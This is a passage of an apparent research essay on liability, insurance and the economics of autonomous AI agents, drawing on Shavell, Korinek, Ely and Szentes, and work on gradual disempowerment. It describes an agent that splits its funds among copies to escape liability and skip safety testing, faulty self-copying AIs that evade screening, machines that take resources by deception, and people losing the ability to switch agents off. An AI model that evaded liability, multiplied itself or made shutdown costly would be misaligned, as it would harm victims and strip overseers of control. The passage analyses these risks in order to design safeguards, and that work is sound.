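| **Total cost to society** | **$100,000** | **$80,000** |
| Agent's expected payment to the victim | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total cost to the agent** | **$20,000** | **$40,000** |

Testing prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth $30,000 to society. It saves the agent only $10,000, so the agent does not test. It would start testing when the saving covered the cost:

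(10% − 5%) × *y* ≥ $30,000, so *y* ≥ $600,000

If the agent pays for the tests from the same wallet, the threshold falls slightly, to $570,000, because a victim cannot recover money the agent has already spent on testing.

The agent also accepts too much dangerous work. Without testing, it expects to pay $20,000 in damages, so it would take the job for any profit above that. Even with testing, society gains only if the job is worth more than $80,000.

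These figures assume strict liability, under which the agent pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, an agent that took proper care would pay nothing. Testing would then save an agent its whole expected payment, which is 10% of its assets, so the threshold would fall to $300,000. Shavell notes that the problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. But a court would have to judge what counts as proper care for an agent, and the agent with $200,000 would still not test.

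Shavell's model also assumes that whoever causes harm can be held liable for it. If victims could identify the responsible agent only half the time, testing would be worth $25,000 to an agent with $1 million. Under strict liability, testing would then not be worth its cost, however much money the agent had.

The calculation describes an agent that considers only its own balance. Qu and colleagues expect good alignment to make harmful strategies less likely, but they do not think it can be relied on when agents are under constant pressure to earn. An agent trained to avoid harming people might run the tests even with only $10 in its wallet. Another might ignore the risk to its money, in which case even a balance of $600,000 would not make it careful.

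### Dividing the money among copies

An agent that has enough money to take care can avoid the need by splitting up. Suppose it starts with $600,000, divides the money equally among separate copies and gives one of them the payment-system job. If a court can reach only the wallet of the copy that did the work, the result is as follows:

| Number of copies | Assets of each | What testing saves the working copy | Most the victim can collect |
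|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $60,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| 100 | $6,000 | $300 | $6,000 |

If the agent splits into ten copies, none of them runs the tests, and the group's expected loss on the job is only $6,000. A single agent's expected cost would be $60,000, half for testing and half for damages. Nine extra copies would cost $2,160 even at the higher set-up price of $240 each, so splitting saves almost $52,000 on this job. If all ten copies took similar work, the expected harm would be $1 million a year, compared with $500,000 if they were careful.

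Companies can divide their assets too, but each new company needs paperwork and usually a bank account, and its owners are often easy to trace. Zucca proposes combining the liabilities of companies under common control. Doing the same for copies of an agent would remove the advantage of splitting, but courts would need evidence that the copies' wallets belonged together. A shared wallet or regular payments to the same developer would provide that evidence, but courts might not find any if the copies had independent wallets.

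### Minimum capital and bonds

Governments could require an agent, or the company that runs it, to have a minimum amount of money before doing risky work. In the example, a minimum of $600,000 would make testing worthwhile. If the minimum applied to each copy of the agent, ten copies would need $6 million.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that requiring a minimum level of assets also excludes people whose work is worth the risk. Suppose an agent with $50,000 can do work worth $150,000 to the client. It would not test, so the expected harm would be $100,000, but society would still gain $50,000 from the job. The best minimum in his model is always lower than the full harm because it has to balance the useful work it prevents against the reckless work it prevents.

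The model assumes that the government can see how much money each person has. But an agent could show an official $600,000 in the morning and send it elsewhere in the afternoon. A bond solves this problem because a bank or court holds the money, and the agent cannot withdraw it while claims against the agent remain unpaid. Qu and colleagues suggest that posting a bond could be one of the duties that come with a limited legal identity for agents.

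Bonds are expensive for small agents. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $600,000 costs $30,000 a year, while the freelance agent makes a profit of $1,460. Regulators would have to set the bond according to the harm each agent could do. That is feasible for an agent that only maintains payment systems, but much harder for a general agent with a browser and an email account, which could write blog posts one week and break into a bank the next.

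### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would let an agent with $200,000 cover $1 million of possible harm without having to hold the full amount. Few such agents would buy it voluntarily. As Shavell explains, if somebody with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. A government would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

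Insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Suppose the payment-system agent must insure the full $1 million, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss:

Premium with testing: 5% × $1,000,000 = $50,000

Premium without testing: 10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The agent saves $50,000 by spending $30,000 on tests, so it runs them. If the insurer cannot tell whether the agent tests, it charges $100,000 either way. The agent then has no reason to test, because the policy pays for every accident.

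Shavell identifies another way insurance can reduce care. An agent with $610,000 and no insurance would test, because testing would save it $30,500. Suppose the law requires its remaining assets and its insurance to add up to $1 million, and the insurer cannot observe testing. The agent buys $433,333 of cover for a premium of $43,333, which leaves it with $566,667 to lose in an accident. Testing now saves it only $28,333, so it stops testing. When insurers cannot observe care, a minimum-asset rule may therefore work better than compulsory insurance.

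Insurers may find agents easier to observe than people in some ways. They could examine logs, run trials before issuing a policy, and use the signed fingerprint from sealed hardware to confirm that an agent was running an approved program. But they would have to inspect an agent again each time it rewrote its own code, and a fingerprint does not show whether the program makes good decisions.

Many accidents could also happen at once. An insurer with 1,000 careful customers would collect $50 million in premiums a year and expect to pay out about the same in claims. If the customers all ran the same model and one flaw caused an accident for each of them, the claims would reach $1 billion. Insurers could limit how many policies they sell for each model or refuse to cover some models.

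An insurer would then have the same kind of power over an agent that a host or model provider has, since withdrawing the policy would stop the agent from working legally. This power would depend on other suppliers refusing to serve uninsured agents. If hosts rented servers to uninsured agents, the agents that caused the most harm would be the least likely to buy a policy.

### Seizing the money

Courts and stablecoin issuers can freeze some of an agent's money after the agent causes harm. Qu and colleagues favour attaching legal duties to an agent's funds in this way, because a court may find a wallet when it can't find a person.

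Only money that somebody can seize counts toward deterrence. An agent with $600,000 might keep $100,000 in stablecoins and the rest in ether that only it has the key to. Its assets in Shavell's formula would then be $100,000, and testing would be worth $5,000 to it. A bond avoids this problem because somebody else already holds the money when the harm occurs.

### Liability for those who deploy or profit

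When a defendant has no money, the simplest solution is often to make someone else pay. The law already holds employers responsible for much of the harm their employees do at work. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if the party held responsible has assets to lose and can control what the injurer does.

Suppose a software company with $5 million launched the payment-system agent and remains liable for it. Testing is worth the full $50,000 to the company, so it would pay for the tests or build them into the agent. It would gain nothing by dividing the agent's $200,000 among copies, since it would be liable for all of them. Qu and colleagues want people who materially enable or benefit from an agent to stay liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. They warn that otherwise, giving the agent its own legal identity could shield whoever launched it from liability.

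The case for continuing liability is strongest against a deployer who chose the agent's tools and could have limited its powers. It is weaker against an investor who receives a small share of the profits and knows nothing about the agent's work. Shavell cites research showing that companies with this kind of liability may keep less capital in the business to protect it from claims, so they can become judgment-proof themselves. Extending liability to every host and model provider would give them a strong reason to inspect their customers, but some would refuse harmless agents as a precaution.

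A deployer may also be poor. A student with $5,000 could launch an agent that did $1 million of harm, and testing would be worth only $250 to the student. For people in this position, Shavell suggests safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt and criminal penalties, especially prison. A court can imprison a student who recklessly released an agent, though not the agent itself. The threat of prison might deter people who know they have little money to lose, as long as investigators can find them.

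If the deployer has died or cannot be found, the victims still need compensation. Some American states have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, and governments could set up a similar fund for victims of agents, financed by a levy on hosts. Raising a host's rate after its customers caused harm would give it a reason to check who they were and keep dangerous agents out, which a flat rate would not.

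## Competition and mutual dependence between people and agents

Lawsuits, bonds and refusals to supply an agent can constrain it only while people own most of the world's energy, land and chips and are willing to withhold them. Agents could outbid people for these resources, or people could keep the resources but find that switching agents off had become too expensive.

### Korinek's model

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes both people and machines as absorbing resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and as supplying labour. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, but, as Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "the basic economic function is the same." The model applies whether or not machines are conscious. Most economic models instead treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest.

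Total output is:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. T is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. People and machines absorb everything the economy produces:

X_h + X_m = Y

Each population then grows or shrinks according to how much it absorbs. The amount that keeps a population constant is its subsistence level. A later version, in Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), includes a formula for the number of people in poor countries. If they receive 90% of subsistence and their number would otherwise grow by 1% per period, it shrinks by about 9% (0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909). Korinek compares people with farm horses, which lived in symbiosis with humans for centuries until tractors made them useless in agriculture.

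### How many people and machines an economy can support

In a simpler version, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, lets machines do the same work as people:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of output going to the owners of the fixed factor. Suppose α is 0.5, the energy supply T is 1, and a million people do 1 unit of work. A million people need 1 unit of output to maintain themselves, and so do a million machines. Without machines, the economy supports exactly one million people.

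If a million machines also do 1 unit of work, the economy can still support only a million people and machines combined, so each machine takes the place of a person. If a million machines do 4 units of work, it can support many more. The table gives some points on the frontier, which is the set of largest combinations of people and machines the economy can sustain.

| People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output | Share of the energy that people own | Share of a person's needs that wages cover |
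|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 100% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 56% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 3.08 | 3.58 | 24% | 14% |
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% | – |

Machines can therefore be good for people. In this example, the economy supports a third more people with some machines than with none. Korinek shows that this happens once machines are productive enough relative to their upkeep:

(1 − α) × A_m ÷ s_m > A_h ÷ s_h

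The subsistence levels s_h and s_m are both 1 here, so machines begin to help people when a million machines do more than 2 units of work.

The last row shows an economy with no people. Four million machines do 16 units of work and produce √16 = 4 units of output, which is exactly what they need to maintain themselves. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy doesn't need people to buy its products. Machines can buy the energy, parts and repairs that other machines sell.

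Ownership of the energy determines the economy's position on the frontier. In the first row, people receive 0.33 in wages and 1.00 in rent, while machines earn just enough for their upkeep. Korinek points out that this row fits a legal arrangement in which people own the machines as well as one in which the machines are free but own nothing. Whether AI agents are legal persons therefore matters less in the model than who collects the rent on energy and land.

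Machines could gain a share of that rent by earning more than people or by saving more patiently. They could also take resources by force or deception. Korinek's example is the computer virus, which absorbs resources outside any market.

### Bidding for energy

A person can lose access to energy without anybody breaking the law. Suppose a machine turns one unit of energy into goods worth 3, and a person who needs that unit to live produces goods worth 2. If there are enough machines to use all the energy, competition among them pushes its price up to 3. A person who owns nothing can pay at most 2 and gets none.

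Now suppose four people own equal shares of ten units of energy. They keep four units to live on and sell the other six to the machines for 18. Their own work produces another 8, so each person has goods worth 6.50. Without the machines, each would have 2.

A person could survive on less than an equal share. Owning a third of a unit of energy brings in 1, which, added to earnings of 2, is exactly enough to buy the one unit they need. But if machines improved until they made goods worth 30 from each unit, the price of a unit would rise to 30. A person who still earned only 2 would then need to own 93% of a unit to survive.

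Comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem. Korinek explains in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* that the theory predicts that both sides gain from trade, but not that people can make a living from it.

### Three ways to protect people

If machines keep becoming more productive, Korinek's model predicts that human wages and population will shrink towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

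- People keep all the rent, and AI agents have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into people's goods.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

Machines need energy. They also need human technicians and chip factories today, but an industry that could maintain and reproduce itself would no longer need them. In the long run, people would have to rely on ownership.

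Korinek suggests three policies. The most direct is a guaranteed subsistence income, which would have to rise with the price of what people need. In the energy example, a payment of 1 is enough when energy costs 3, but a person would need 28 when it costs 30.

Korinek's second proposal is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights in scarce resources. If each person held a permanent right to one unit of energy and could not sell it, they would keep it however high the price rose. Without the ban on selling, a person short of money might sell the right and be unable to buy it back. The rule would depend on authorities keeping agents from acquiring the energy through people acting for them.

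Governments could also steer technology towards inventions that augment human labour, which Korinek favours in a memo on this proposal. If a new tool let a person produce goods worth 4 from a unit of energy, the person could outbid the machine for that energy. That would help only until machines could produce more than 4, so steering technology looks like a temporary solution.

The model's assumption of a fixed supply holds better for land than for energy. Binder expects electricity generation to grow rapidly, which would make energy cheaper unless machines multiplied equally fast. Population also no longer follows subsistence income in rich countries. The model is therefore more useful for understanding who could afford scarce resources than for forecasting population size.

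Machines are also far from owning much. Korinek counted US investment in 2018, $3.6 trillion or 18% of GDP, as machine absorption, compared with 68% for household consumption. That category includes ordinary buildings and equipment that people own and use, so it is a poor measure of how much AI agents control.

### Machines that copy themselves too readily

Owning energy protects people only if they can direct it to machines that serve them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the electricity and every company, yet end up with nothing to consume.

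Each machine in the model contains an AI that divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. Suppose each machine produces 3 units. A good machine makes one copy to replace itself and leaves 2 units for people. A slightly faulty machine makes 1.1 copies on average and leaves 1.9. After ten generations, a faulty machine will have about 2.6 descendants, while a good one will still have one.

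People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug it. Ely and Szentes call this apparently the best case for humans. What happens next depends on what buyers know about the machines:

- **Buyers can read the AI's code perfectly.** They can refuse to pay for copies of faulty machines. Companies then have no reason to supply those machines with much electricity, and the faulty design dies out.
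- **Buyers know nothing about the AI.** Every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. Machines that make more copies spread until machines produce only machines. Electricity and machines then both have a price of zero, so owning them brings people no income.
- **Buyers see an imperfect measurement.** They can estimate how many copies the seller's machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is still an economy that produces nothing for people, however accurate the measurement is.

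The last result is surprising, because buyers can reject any machine whose measurement is outside the normal range. But a machine with a very small fault usually looks normal. Even if buyers destroyed every copy that failed the test, the faulty design would multiply in each generation by at least:

h × G(1 + a − h)

Here *h* is the number of copies a machine makes, *a* is the largest possible measurement error, and G gives the probability that the machine passes. Suppose larger errors are steadily less likely, with the probability reaching zero at an error of 0.1. A machine that makes 1.1 copies passes half the time, so its line of descendants shrinks (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55). One that makes 1.01 copies passes 99.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation.

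The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not how long it takes, and better measurement can still delay that outcome considerably. At 0.5% per generation, the faulty line needs about 140 generations to double. If measurements were ten times as accurate, even the best-adapted faulty machine would need about 14,000 generations to double under the same strict screening. People could use that time to find the fault by other means.

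In Ely and Szentes' model, nobody can alter the AI, and every machine copies its own code exactly onto the machines it makes. In practice, developers choose which models to copy and can withdraw a bad one. *The Selfish Machine* also questions how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI. Ely and Szentes' argument applies best where agents pay for their own copies and nobody reviews the copies' code, as in the Automaton experiment.

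### The cost of switching agents off

People can also become dependent on agents. In Emerson's account, power depends on the alternatives available to both sides, so a company that cannot operate without its agents has less power over them, even if it owns every server they use.

A hypothetical insurance company uses AI agents to process claims. In the first year, the employees who used to do this work are still there, and a month without the agents would cost $50,000 in overtime. Five years later, those employees have left, nobody remembers the old procedures, and a month without the agents would cost $5 million.

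Suppose the agents might have a fault that would cause $10 million of damage, and that a month is long enough to find and repair it. Switching them off is worthwhile if:

*p* × $10 million > cost of switching off

Here *p* is the probability that the fault exists. In the first year, the company should switch the agents off if *p* is above 0.5%. After five years, it should do so only if *p* is above 50%, even though its legal right to stop them has not changed.

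The same can happen to a whole country. Barnett rates widespread dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and some people now rely on AI companions. AI companies also lobby against restrictions and could use their models to influence public opinion. Barnett cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. However, Barnett considers the companies' influence reversible, and job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI.

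Barnett's plan to let people keep using existing models would make restraint more acceptable, but only by leaving today's agents running.

### How dependent organisations were in 2026

In 2026, people could easily do without agents that operated as independent businesses. The payment counts and business tests described earlier suggest that few suppliers would have noticed losing them as customers.

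Organisations rely much more on AI as a tool, though it is harder to say how badly they would cope without it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to push the cost of measurable work towards zero, which would give companies a strong reason to delegate more of it. They also thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" on their paper and credit themselves with "intent and verification". Authors who still check everything could probably finish a paper without chatbots, but they might find it harder after years of checking work instead of doing it.

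The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a more useful test, but it showed only that the economy could manage without two models when customers could switch to others. Managing without all of them would be much harder. President Macron's complaint about the American "switch" also showed that some of the harm falls on foreigners, who have no vote in the decision.

Texas ordered that Crusoe's data centre be able to shed its full load, which is some evidence that regulators will insist on being able to cut off a site. Using that ability will be harder than having it, especially when a cut would stop services that many people need.

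### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control without any agent attacking them or refusing an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Replacing people with AI would weaken that dependence.

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and influence what companies produce by spending it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the power to strike, and they would have less to spend unless they owned capital or received payments from the state.

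States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues liken a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which needs its citizens' cooperation less. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent.

Ideologies face a similar limit because they depend on human followers. One that ruins its followers usually loses ground because their communities fail. But if AI systems could produce and spread ideas for one another, a harmful ideology might survive without human followers.

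These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which would make it easier to replace more workers. This could happen even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly. People might even grow richer while making fewer of the important decisions. In a worse outcome, they would no longer be able to afford land or energy, as in Korinek's model.

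Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people's participation in the economy. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict rules may fall behind one that does not.

A cautious country falls behind faster when the gap in growth rates is larger. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the cautious one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 10%. After ten years, the cautious one still accounts for 39% of their combined output, which leaves it time to negotiate. If the other grows by 55% a year instead, the cautious one's share falls to 2%. The argument that competition makes restraint impossible is therefore much stronger if AI produces extremely fast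 growth.

Kulveit and colleagues also identify a weakness in redistribution. People who live on state payments depend on a government that needs them less because it can tax AI companies. A guaranteed income would therefore leave them exposed if the government stopped paying. Individually owned property would be somewhat safer, because the government would have to seize it rather than just leave a payment out of its budget.

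### Whether institutions would adapt

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out the mechanisms that would produce it. This criticism seems only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain in some detail why companies and states would adopt AI. They explain less well why people who had lost their economic importance would also lose their political rights.

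The comparison with oil states is inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in many countries live largely on state pensions and still have considerable political influence, because they vote. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among people who work. No society has yet been able to do without human labour, so neither view has a close historical precedent.

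Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's brief *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) argues that people choose how AI develops, and that the main conflict is among people rather than between people and machines. It also argues that everyone affected by an algorithm's decisions should have a say in them. Korinek co-founded the organisation. Hadfield and Koh similarly call the future of an economy with AI agents a design choice.

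The energy example supports the point about conflicts among people. Suppose one of the four people owns all ten units, keeps one, sells nine to the machines for 27 and produces goods worth 2. Total output is 29, compared with 26 when all four owned the energy equally. Human ownership has survived, but the other three people cannot afford any energy and have nothing to live on.

Broad ownership would address that problem, but owners would also have to remain able to stop their agents. Suppose the insurance company spent $200,000 a year keeping some staff trained to process claims, which reduced the cost of a month without agents from $5 million to $500,000. The company could then justify switching the agents off if the chance of a fault was above 5%, instead of 50%. A competitor that skipped the training would save $200,000 a year, so a regulator might have to require every insurer to provide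 it.
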